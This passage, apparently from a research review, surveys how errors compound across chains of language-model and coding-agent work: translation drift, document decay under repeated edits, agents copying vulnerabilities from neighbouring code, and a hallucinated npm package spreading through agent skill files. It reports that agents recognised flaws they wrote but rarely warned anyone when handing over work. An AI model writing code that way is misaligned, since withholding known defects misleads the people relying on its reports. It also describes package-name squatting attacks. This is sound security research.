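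Both accounts may be right about their own experiments. Zhu and Griffiths had GPT-4 choose words at random according to its probabilities, and a program supplied the data for each new step. Ren and colleagues had the models generate the examples as well, and their chains converged faster when word choice was less random. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* applies the same theory to models whose weights change, which belongs to the training route. When models discuss a topic with each other, their opinions may settle without a long chain. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that opinions settled within one or two steps, mostly near the view that the model expresses alone.

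### Chains that can lose facts

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured errors rather than changes in tone or word choice. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged what share of the statements in each result the original supported. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After 100 round trips through Thai, the text described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion.

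Translation through French did far less damage than translation through Thai. For news articles, the average change in the score between measurements was −0.004 with Llama and −0.007 with Mistral through French, compared with −0.018 and −0.038 through Thai. These figures are useful for comparing languages, but they can't be constant losses per round trip, because a hundred losses of 0.038 would add up to 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

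The timing of the damage is clearer in harder chains. In one set, the text passed through both French and Thai in each round, with Llama and Mistral sharing the work. The score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. It therefore fell by an average of about nine percentage points per round over the first ten rounds, then barely changed because so little of the original was left.

Damage can also level off while most of the text is still correct. When Llama chose the most probable word almost every time, its translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady. Accuracy kept falling when word choice was more random. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also reduced the losses.

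### Repeated edits by newer models

All of those models are now old. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, some from early 2026, on documents from 52 fields. It measured damage rather than tone, so it doesn't show whether newer models have different attractors in the telephone game.

Each test paired an edit with its reverse. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merged them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so any difference in content counted as damage. The researchers wrote a comparison program for each kind of document, so that changing "200 g" to "0.2 kg" would not count as an error but changing it to "800 g" would.

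| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Points lost per edit, first ten | Points lost per edit, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The newer models did far better than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but the best three still lost about a quarter of the content on average. In a longer run, GPT-5.4's score fell to 66.2 after 50 edits, then more slowly to 58.7 after 100, a loss of about 0.15 points per edit in the second half.

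That slowdown is partly due to the experiment's design. Most documents had fewer than ten kinds of edit, so later rounds repeated earlier ones. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single pair of edits ten times, its score nearly levelled off at 87, compared with 67 when the edits varied. A software project that keeps producing new kinds of task is more like the varied version, so its documents may not stabilize as easily.

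About 80% of the damage came from individual round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, although the averages suggest gradual wear. Over 20 edits, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's included at least one such drop. With the Claude models, about a quarter of the damage was missing content. The rest was content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to spot.

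Scores on short tests were again poor predictors of scores on long chains. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but after 20 edits, GPT-5 scored 48 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.

Code survived much better than prose. Through 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of Python content, and Python was the only field where most models did so. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, code and configuration files averaged 95.6% and everyday documents averaged 89.9%. Texts with more ordinary prose tended to score lower, so a repository's documentation may decay faster than its code.

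But a high score means only that the content survived, including any flaws in it. If a Python file started without a needed length check, it would still lack one after a model made all 20 edits perfectly. In the two-state chain, careful editing lowers *u* because the agent introduces fewer flaws, but it may also lower *v* because the agent leaves existing flaws alone.

### What these chains leave out

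A coding agent can usually also compile the program, run the tests and look up earlier versions. Compilers and tests would stop some of this damage in code, but very little in documentation.

When Laban and colleagues let four GPT models read and write files and run Python code, the models did worse than they had without these tools. GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits was 68.3 with the tools and 71.5 without them. The setup was basic, though, and gave the models no earlier versions to compare against. The test documents were also far smaller than most repositories, which probably made the task easier. In a separate test without tools, GPT-5.4 scored 91 after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 60 when the documents were ten times as long.

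Access to earlier versions could greatly reduce the number of errors that accumulate. Suppose each round of editing corrupts 3% of the correct statements in a manual. Without repairs, 78% of the statements are wrong after 50 rounds. If agents also compare the manual with its original version and restore 30% of the corrupted statements each round, the wrong share settles at about 9%. This works only if the original was right. If the first version of `read_name` had no length check, restoring it brings the flaw back.

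## Coding agents copying vulnerabilities from neighbouring code

An agent that makes careful edits to a file leaves the file's existing flaws in place. When it writes new code, that code could in principle be better than the code around it. Sun and colleagues tested whether this happens by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of the related code in the repository.

### Identical tasks in secure and insecure surroundings

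Half of the experiment used web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, store data and answer requests. The 96 backend tasks were based on 24 applications, such as a template manager and an auction tracker. The agent received a specification and built the application in its own folder, with up to five finished applications in neighbouring folders. These used the same framework as the new application but had no connection to it, so the agent could have ignored them. For comparison, agents also did the same tasks without neighbouring applications.

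To create the neighbouring code, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each wrote ten versions of every application. The researchers kept the version that failed the fewest functional tests and repaired its remaining failures. They then prepared a small patch for each type of vulnerability. The secure neighbour had all the patches applied, while the insecure one had none but worked just as well in ordinary use.

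The other half used 20 pairs of tasks in public C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document renderer Ghostscript. Each pair was based on a memory vulnerability that the project had since fixed. The researchers removed the affected lines and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning the vulnerability. They also found similar code elsewhere in the repository and edited it by hand to follow a secure pattern in one version of the repository and an insecure pattern in the other. The agent then had to write the missing code. Because it needed the surrounding code to do this, these tasks have no version without neighbouring code, and so no neutral baseline.

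The main measure is the share of attempts that are both correct and secure, meaning that the backend passed every functional test and withstood every attack that applied to it. Counting only vulnerable programs would be misleading, because a program that doesn't run can't be attacked. One attack looks for path traversal, a flaw that lets outsiders reach files outside the intended folder. The test plants a marker file and requests it through several disguised paths, and the attack succeeds if the application reads that file or writes outside its folder.

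The C and C++ code had to compile and was then run on an input known to trigger the original vulnerability. If the program crashed, the code was vulnerable. This is a good test for one specific flaw but a weak test of correctness, because code that compiled counted as correct even if it did the wrong thing.

### How much the neighbours mattered

Three agents, running on GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the backends. On average, the joint score was 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbouring code than when the agents worked alone, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbouring code. GLM 5.3 lost the most from insecure neighbouring code (4.5 points), while GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most from secure code (9.0 points).

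These effects are small enough to need a check against chance. Each agent made 288 attempts in each condition. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a difference between two conditions could be about four points for one agent and 2.4 points for all three combined. The 3.4-point loss is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is much stronger evidence. All three agents' results changed in the expected direction in both comparisons.

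The C and C++ results are much clearer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joined the other three models for these tasks, and all five scored far lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, falling from 91% in the secure context to 42% in the insecure one. Up to 58% of its attempts in the insecure context were therefore vulnerable, though some may have failed for other reasons, such as not compiling.

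Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger in C and C++ because agents working in those languages have to use the surrounding code. That is plausible, but the scoring probably contributes too. Each C or C++ task tests one flaw, and the researchers made sure there was a matching example nearby. A backend undergoes many tests at once, so an attempt that breaks for an unrelated reason scores zero regardless of the neighbouring code.

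The results suggest that agents imitate particular patterns in neighbouring code, rather than doing sloppier work in general because their surroundings are insecure. When the researchers gave agents neighbours whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new application, the security of the new code changed little, and in no consistent direction. When the neighbours shared a type of flaw with the task, agents introduced more of that type. The increases were largest for path traversal, poorly protected passwords and other credentials, and cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser). Five neighbours also had a stronger effect than one, whether they made the new code more or less secure.

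The C and C++ projects are public, so the models may have seen the original code in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve a project's original source in half of its runs, but the researchers had disabled network access. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original in 64% of its reasoning traces. Insecure examples still led the agents to write insecure code, even if they remembered the original.

### A missing check in smart-card software

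One task comes from OpenSC, a set of programs for smart cards. Each file on a card has an address, which is its parent folder's path followed by a two-byte number. The agent had to complete a function that builds a new file's address and, if that address is taken, adds one to the number and tries again. The task description didn't mention that the address must fit in a fixed amount of memory.

Another file in the repository does the same job for a different kind of card. In the secure version, this code checks that the path has room for two more bytes before appending them, and stops with an error if it doesn't, whereas the insecure version appends them without checking.

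In both runs that Sun and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.6 Sol found the example file, copied its logic almost exactly, and produced code that compiled. When the example was secure, the model also copied its length check, and the known crash input did not crash the program. The same input did crash the program written from the insecure example, where the model left the check out.

The agent worked in much the same way each time, using the nearest similar function as a template, so its method was neither careful nor careless in itself. The second agent in the invented project used `read_name` similarly.

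### Asking agents to be careful

The researchers then added instructions to the prompt. One was to explore the repository and follow its structure and code style. Another was "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." A third was a general reminder to follow good security practice, with no mention of existing code.

| Instruction added | Gap between secure and insecure context in C and C++ |
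|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

Asking for a consistent style, an ordinary and usually sensible request, made results worse in insecure repositories. In the backend tasks, it doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighbouring code.

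When the neighbouring code was insecure, a warning to be careful brought Claude Opus 5 back to the score it reached without neighbouring code, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with no instruction. But agents given the warning also gained less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the existing style. Sun and colleagues conclude that caution makes agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell good examples from bad ones.

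The general security reminder may be the most useful of the three, because it substantially improved backends even without neighbouring code. It didn't remove the effect of bad examples, though. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% in the secure C and C++ context and 68% in the insecure one.

Older models seem to have responded less to such reminders. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) gave five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 programming tasks with security risks. Telling the models to apply good security practice lowered the share of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analysis tool identified the vulnerabilities, and they used different tasks, so comparing the two results doesn't reliably show how much models have improved.

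### Recognising a flaw and writing it anyway

Sun and colleagues tested whether the agents had copied dangerous code because they failed to recognise the danger. They took finished conversations in which three of the agents had written vulnerable C and C++ code in insecure contexts, and made two copies of each. They asked the agent to review its code for bugs in one copy and to explain why it had written the code that way in the other.

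The agents named the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of the reviews, not counting vague warnings. The rates for the three agents ranged from 64.2% to 75.8%. In 76.5% of the explanations, the agents said they had followed other code that contained a similar flaw. But they had rarely mentioned the vulnerability when handing over their work. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in 11.8% of its flawed implementations and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

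A model's explanation after the event may not describe what caused its choice. Here the controlled comparison already shows that the neighbouring code made a difference, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the explanations, which are consistent with it. The agents reviewed only vulnerable code, so the review figures don't measure how often they would have reported a bug in sound code. *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* (2023) found that ChatGPT usually recognised serious vulnerabilities in its own programs, but sometimes also judged secure ones to be vulnerable.

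Even without a bad example to copy, models write flaws that they can recognise. In that 2023 study, only 5 of ChatGPT's 21 programs were secure at first. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 programs that the models had written and a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,382 questions about secure coding and compared models' answers with the security of the code that models and agents produced. Better knowledge was associated with more secure code, but models often failed to apply principles they understood.

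Agents probably copy vulnerabilities because writing code and checking it are different tasks for a model, and a nearby template makes it easy to write code without checking it. This is more likely to be the main cause than a lack of security knowledge.

If that is right, a separate review could prevent many of the copies. Suppose half of the new code is vulnerable, a review finds 70% of those cases and the agent repairs every one it finds. The vulnerable share then falls from 50% to 15%. Sun and colleagues recommend a review stage, but their experiment measured only how well vulnerabilities were recognised, so the repair rate used here is an assumption. Standard scanners may be a poor substitute for this review. *SPLASH* (2026) reports that they flagged only 15% of insecure programs and 12% of secure ones.

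### Earlier work on flawed context

Researchers noticed this imitation as soon as code models became useful. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, included tests with subtle bugs in the prompt. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap in correctness between prompts with and without bugs grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives an explanation. In the public code used for training, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that is good at predicting what comes next will follow a bug with more bugs.

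Good context helped early models too. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) tested GitHub's Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, on 54 programming scenarios and found a vulnerability in 44% of the 1,084 valid programs. In one scenario, Copilot had to write code that checked whether a user was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 programs contained a hard-coded password or similar secret. When the prompt also included lines that loaded the database credentials safely, only 1 of 22 programs contained one.

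Copilot also repeated specific human mistakes. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) gave it C and C++ code from just before the point where a person had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25% of the time. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes a case where GPT-3.5's code completion contained a bug that the project had already fixed.

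The largest effects come from experiments in which the model had to continue flawed code. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took half-finished solutions to short programming problems and reversed one operator, for example by changing a plus to a minus. The share of one model's completions that passed the tests fell from 54.9% to 3.1%. With no partial code, the model's pass rate was 9.3%, so the flawed start was worse than none. But unlike modern agents, these models couldn't go back and correct the bad line.

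Code can influence a model even if it doesn't run. Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores but a model still reads. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inserted such comments containing defects into 1,000 Python files, then had the programming tools Copilot and Cursor complete the surrounding code with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The number of outputs with the same defect rose by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the tool and model. It still rose when they deleted the second half of the comment, so the tools weren't just copying text. Telling the tools to ignore the comment removed at most about a fifth of the defects.

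More recent code editors automatically gather context from other files, which makes them more like agents. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that suggest a programmer's next edit. An open model used in one such editor repeated insecure patterns from the programmer's recent edits in 33% of trials, and carried insecure code from test files into production code in every trial. The model also chose weak cryptography in 90% of trials when its context contained no insecure example, so its existing tendencies may account for part of these results.

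Sun and colleagues extend this earlier work by testing current models as agents that choose which files to read, and by using paired repositories to isolate the effect of the examples.

### Whether vulnerabilities build up over time

Sun and colleagues infer from these results that vulnerabilities could accumulate as later agents copy code that earlier agents had copied. They suggest that a single vulnerable implementation could start this cycle, and that the least careful contributor may set the standard for everyone else.

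Several of their findings make such a cycle plausible. Agents copied flaws of the relevant type, copied more when there were more examples, and seldom warned anyone. Flaws can also arise without an attacker or a careless human. *SPLASH* reports that 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure on a set of 80 tasks, and that the share for agents was about a third.

The experiment measured only one step, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show a cycle. GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote secure code 42% of the time when all the similar code was insecure, and up to 9% of its attempts were vulnerable when all the similar code was secure. This is some evidence against unlimited growth. If rates like these stayed constant, the flawed share would settle somewhere in between, as in the two-state chain, although the number of vulnerable places could still rise.

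The data gives even less support to the claim about a single bad example. The C and C++ tests compared repositories where the similar code was secure with ones where it was insecure, but most real projects contain both. An agent that finds nine functions with a length check and one without may follow the majority, fix the inconsistency, or open only the file with the unchecked function and copy it. The flaw could therefore stay where it is, be removed, or spread, and the experiment can't show which is most likely.

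The tasks also came from parts of repositories where copying was unusually easy. Of 804 vulnerabilities whose fix changed a single function, only 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the repository. The researchers examined about 50 of those and kept 20. This is a reasonable way to study copying, but the 35-point gap doesn't describe new code in general, because later agents have less to imitate when a flaw has no similar code elsewhere in the repository.

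The experiment also had no human review or security scanner between steps to catch flaws, and the agent's instructions for the OpenSC task were to leave all other code unchanged. In real projects, maintainers and agents sometimes repair old code.

A cycle requires agents to copy from other agents. The backend tests come closest to this, since models wrote the neighbouring applications, but the effect there was small. The large effect comes from projects whose code was mostly not written by the agents under test. This difference may not matter much, because the flawed OpenSC function looks almost identical to its template, and a later agent would probably be just as likely to copy it. Testing this extrapolation would mean merging each agent's code, giving the next agent a related task, and repeating this many times, with a clean control.

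## An invented package name and other errors in agent-written instructions

Flawed code usually stays in its own repository unless someone copies it. Instructions for agents spread more easily because people share them between projects. A skill file is a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as upgrading an old web application. An AGENTS.md file (CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's Claude Code) holds general instructions for one repository, and agents usually load it at the start of every session. Agents can write both kinds of file. Compilers and tests don't check these files, so a mistake can remain until someone acts on it, and sometimes even after that.

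### How react-codeshift reached 237 repositories

One well-documented case involves npm, the public registry where programmers publish JavaScript packages. A tool called npx runs a package by name and offers to download it if it isn't already on the computer. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that he registered the name react-codeshift on npm on 14 January 2026. Nobody had ever published a package with that name, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions to run it.

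Eriksen traced the name to one commit of 17 October 2025 in wshobson/agents, a public collection of material for coding agents. The commit added 47 skill files that a model had generated, and Eriksen saw no sign that anyone had reviewed them. At least two of the files contained commands beginning `npx react-codeshift`. The commands were meant to run scripts that automatically update old code after changes to React, a popular library for building web pages. A real package called jscodeshift runs such scripts, and another, react-codemod, is a set of them for React. The model seems to have blended the two names.

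That explanation is an inference from the names, though a convincing one. *What is Slopsquatting?*, a later Aikido article by Durnas, presents the company's account of how the files came about as a guess. The commands also looked right, with file paths resembling those of real React scripts. SkillsCat, an online directory, hosts a copy of one of the files, *react-modernization*, which has a correct command for installing jscodeshift a few lines above the invented one.

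Eriksen found that all 237 repositories led back to the same source, by several paths.

| Path | Repositories | Who probably made the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forks that kept the file in the same folder | About 100 | People copying the whole collection |
| One user's own projects | 30 or more | One person, perhaps with a script |
| Copies in rearranged folders | A handful | Unknown |
| A Japanese translation | Apparently 1 | A person or a model |
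| A copy with `npx` changed to `bunx`, a similar tool | 1 | A person or an agent |

These paths account for roughly 140 repositories. Eriksen doesn't break down the rest, but describes the copies as almost entirely direct forks. A fork is a user's own copy of a whole repository, which GitHub makes on request.

Someone who forks a collection of dozens of skills may never read any of them, so the 237 copies mostly reflect the collection's popularity. A correct command in the same file would have spread just as far. Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow". Most of the copies came straight from the original, with little sign of long chains of copying.

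The translation and the switch to `bunx` are more like successive steps in propagation, because each required a person or a model to read the text and rewrite it, and the invented name remained both times.

### Whether agents ran the command

Eriksen also describes the case as agents teaching agents, but the evidence for that is much weaker. It consists of npm's download counts, which were about 74 on the day he published an empty package under the name, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to security scanners and to mirrors that copy the registry, and the later ones to agents following the skill files.

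But in a companion article, *npx Confusion*, Eriksen estimates that every new version of a package gets 60 to 100 automatic downloads, and that totals below about 100 are probably all noise. React-codeshift's total over six days was about 86. His argument therefore depends on the 12 downloads that came after the first day, when unused packages normally get none. Those 12 are weak evidence, since a person trying the command or a late scanner could account for some of them. Aikido also sells protection against malicious packages, which gives it a reason to present the threat as serious. Agents plausibly ran the command somewhere, but the download counts can't confirm it.

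Wrong commands can also arise without a model inventing them. The companion article covers 128 unclaimed package names that Aikido registered, which drew 121,539 downloads in about seven months. The most popular, openapi-generator-cli, is an easy mistake for a real package with a longer name, and another name came from a database tool's own documentation. openapi-generator-cli had 3,994 downloads in a single week, and react-codeshift was a minor case by comparison.

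### Why the error lasted and where it stopped

Ordinary development was unlikely to expose the invented name. A project's tests don't usually run the commands in its skill files, and programmers upgrade React only occasionally. Before January, anyone who ran the command would have got an error because the package didn't exist. An agent could then look for the right tool and finish its task, but the faulty file would stay in somebody else's repository.

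Someone eventually corrected the original skill, which used the real jscodeshift by 7 March 2026, the date of Snyk's security audit *react-modernization* (2026). Snyk had already recorded the real tool in another published copy on 16 February, so the correction probably came within about a month of Eriksen registering the name.

The correction didn't automatically reach existing copies, because each copy keeps the version its owner took unless the owner updates it. The SkillsCat copy, which comes from another user's repository, kept the invented command. Tessl's *react-modernization* describes a copy in a different project that has the corrected command.

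Eriksen found no major projects among the repositories that had copied the command, but the source was fairly well known. skills.sh's *react-modernization*, an undated page in a skill registry, lists 36,800 GitHub stars for the collection and 8,800 installations of this skill. Many of those installations may have come after the correction, because the registry first recorded the skill on 20 January 2026.

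The name react-codeshift probably stayed out of major projects because agents that use a skill don't normally write its text into the project. An agent following this skill would run a command and save the updated React code, which wouldn't contain the name. The name spread only when someone copied the skill file, and large projects have little reason to fork a general collection of skills. By contrast, an agent that used `read_name` as a template added another function without a length check, which the next agent could copy.

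Large organisations make these errors too. Durnas recounts an earlier case in which models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, although the real tool was part of a package with a different name. In early 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the README of one of its public repositories. Readers are expected to follow a README's instructions, so a wrong command there can reach many people even if nobody copies the file.

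### How often models invent package names

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He counted a package name as invented only if two separate lookups failed to find it in the registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, or if someone had registered it after the model used it. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. A similar study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the best models have improved little, while the open model in Churilov's test now does about as well as the others.

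The rates were lower for JavaScript, at 1.7% to 2.9%. But if a set of skill files mentions 100 packages and each name has an independent 2% chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invented name is 87%. This estimate probably overstates the risk for an agent that tries its commands before writing them down, because Churilov measured single replies.

All five models invented the same 104 names. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports a similar pattern when agents recommend skills. The agents invented 5,669 different names, but the 500 most common made up 57% of the invented recommendations. The same wrong name in two repositories therefore does not prove that one copied the other. In the two-state chain, the models may just share a high *u* for that name. With react-codeshift, the matching files and folders establish copying.

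About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study gained a real package within six months, and the rate was the same whether or not his list had made the name public. Attackers therefore don't seem to be rushing to register these names, although at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

The simplest check is to look up every package name in a skill file, but this no longer catches an invented name once someone registers it. Before January 2026, the lookup would have caught react-codeshift. Now it succeeds because Eriksen's harmless placeholder exists. It would also succeed if an attacker had registered the name first, so a useful check has to examine who published the package and what it does.

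### Copies that miss their corrections

Most copied skills receive little maintenance. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) collected 18,463 skills from the skills.sh registry and 23,199 from other GitHub repositories. They matched copies to originals by name and text similarity. After excluding skills unrelated to software engineering, they had 2,462 copies to follow.

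Three-quarters of the copies were almost identical to the original when they entered the repository, and 53% never changed afterwards. Of those unchanged copies, 40.2% had missed at least one update to the original. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the original had changed, and 62.3% of those copies had diverged instead of taking the update.

Together, these figures imply that the original changed after adoption for about 1,210 copies, and that roughly 950 of those copies (79%) were not updated to include the change. If owners adopt corrections at the same rate as other changes, nearly four in five copies would keep an error that the original's author had fixed, unless their owners found it themselves. The share could be higher for the kind of copy that carried react-codeshift, because Gao and colleagues excluded forks and repositories with fewer than ten stars. However, skills are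 new, and the owners of many copies had only had months to update them.

The edits were mostly additions, which outnumbered removals by about six to one in skills with no known original. Guidance on tools and scripts, where a wrong command would appear, changed in about a third of the edited skills that Gao and colleagues examined closely. Advice on handling failures changed in only 6% to 7%. They didn't check whether any of the instructions were right, or distinguish agents' edits from people's, so the study measures opportunities for correction rather than the survival of errors.

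General instruction files have similar problems. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) checked the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files of 100 popular repositories for six faults that practitioners' articles warn about. The researchers used a language model to look for four of the faults, then checked its results by hand.

| Fault | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
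|---|---|---|
| Style rules that automatic tools already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| 200 lines or more | 42 | Not needed |
| Specialised instructions that belong in a skill file | 35 | 29 |
| Contradictory instructions | 28 | 16 |
| No change since the file's creation | 24 | Not needed |
| References to other files without an explanation | 16 | 14 |

The team reports at least one fault in 91 of the files, though that total seems to include some of the false alarms. Most of these faults waste space without misleading anyone, but the contradictions are more serious. One file gave two different folders for new components, so an agent couldn't follow both. The 24 unchanged files are also a warning sign, because all of those projects kept changing their code, two of them through more than 1,500 further commits. The researchers regard such files as unreviewed output from an agent's setup command, but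 a single commit doesn't show whether an agent or a person wrote the file.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Good instructions help agents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks, from science to office work. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

For three of the combinations, the team also tested skills that agents had written. One agent studied the task and wrote skill files without solving it. A second agent then attempted the task using those files, without access to the first agent's reasoning.

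| Agent | No skills | Agent-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with the agent-written skills than with no skills at all. The team's inspection of individual runs suggests that errors in the files were only part of the cause. With Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 runs they inspected never opened or mentioned the skill files, so the contents can't have affected those results. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task.

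Wrong content did lead to a wrong result in at least one case, a task to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The first agent wrote that the scan's measurements were in millimetres, called this a "critical gotcha" and included a script that converted them by a factor of 1,000. In both attempts, the second agent ran the script without questioning it and got a mass that was off by a factor of about 1,000, although every other step was right. The curated skill included a warning against assuming millimetres.

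Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the scoring to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the first agent's assumption may have been defensible. The example still shows how one agent can treat another's guess as fact. Confident wording in a warning probably makes this worse, since the warning then reads as if it came from hard experience.

The largest success among the inspected runs was misleading in the opposite way. An agent-written skill beat the curated one at fixing a web page because the first agent had listed the exact faulty components and everything the test would check, details that would be of little use on another page.

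The loss from self-written skills was much smaller on an earlier version of the benchmark, averaging 1.3 percentage points, according to *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026). *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which tests a method for improving skills automatically, cautions that the benchmark's tasks and some of their instructions have changed between versions, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. The larger loss on the later version therefore doesn't mean that newer models write worse skills.

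### Generated files for whole repositories

An AGENTS.md file avoids one of these problems because the agent software loads it automatically. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic loading makes generated files useful. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written such a file. The agents worked with no file, with a model-generated file or, in the less-known projects, with the developers' file.

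Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points in the popular projects and 2 points in the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Each of these changes could be due to chance, but the difference between developers' and generated files was barely statistically significant (p = 0.038). Generated files also increased costs by 20% to 23%. Files from stronger models weren't reliably better, because they helped weaker agents slightly in the popular projects and hurt them slightly in the others.

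The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Part of that gap must exist because files are more likely to mention uv when the project relies on it. But adding a file also led agents to run more tests and use more of the project's own tools. If agents follow a wrong instruction as readily as a right one, a single mistake in an AGENTS.md file could affect every session. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't plant mistakes to test this.

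The evidence on cost is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes another study in which these files saved Codex agents time and tokens, but notes that the study didn't control for how the agents received the text. The results from Gloaguen and colleagues also come from models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

### Notes that agents keep rewriting

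An agent that learns from its own work may revise its instructions after every task, so each version of the file is made from the last. *Agentic Context Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues, describes an agent that worked through tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, while a model repeatedly rewrote the agent's whole file of notes. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

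One rewrite removed more than 99% of the text. Zhang and colleagues give this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Laban and colleagues saw similar collapses in their editing experiments, where most of the damage came from occasional large losses.

The proposed remedy is to keep the notes as separate entries. A model proposes new entries or changes to particular ones, and ordinary code merges them into the file, so no single step can rewrite everything. This preserves detail, but it also preserves mistakes, including bad habits such as cheating that one agent's notes might pass to another.

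Losing details at random removes correct entries as readily as wrong ones. Suppose a file has 200 entries, 10 of them wrong, and each full rewrite has a 3% chance of dropping any given entry. After 50 rewrites, about 41 correct entries and 2 wrong ones remain. The file has lost most of its value, and about 5% of its entries are still wrong. To lower that share, something has to test the entries and remove wrong ones faster than correct ones, such as a script that tries each command or an agent that regularly compares the documentation with the code.

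## Agents extending their own code step by step

The agents that copied vulnerabilities each did a single task, but most software grows over months, with each new feature built on the last. Whoever extends an agent's code next has to work with any flaws the agent copied from older code or introduced itself, and with any structural problems it left, such as duplicated code. Studies that follow code through repeated changes have found mostly new flaws and structural problems, with little direct evidence of copied flaws.

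### A benchmark that works as a chain

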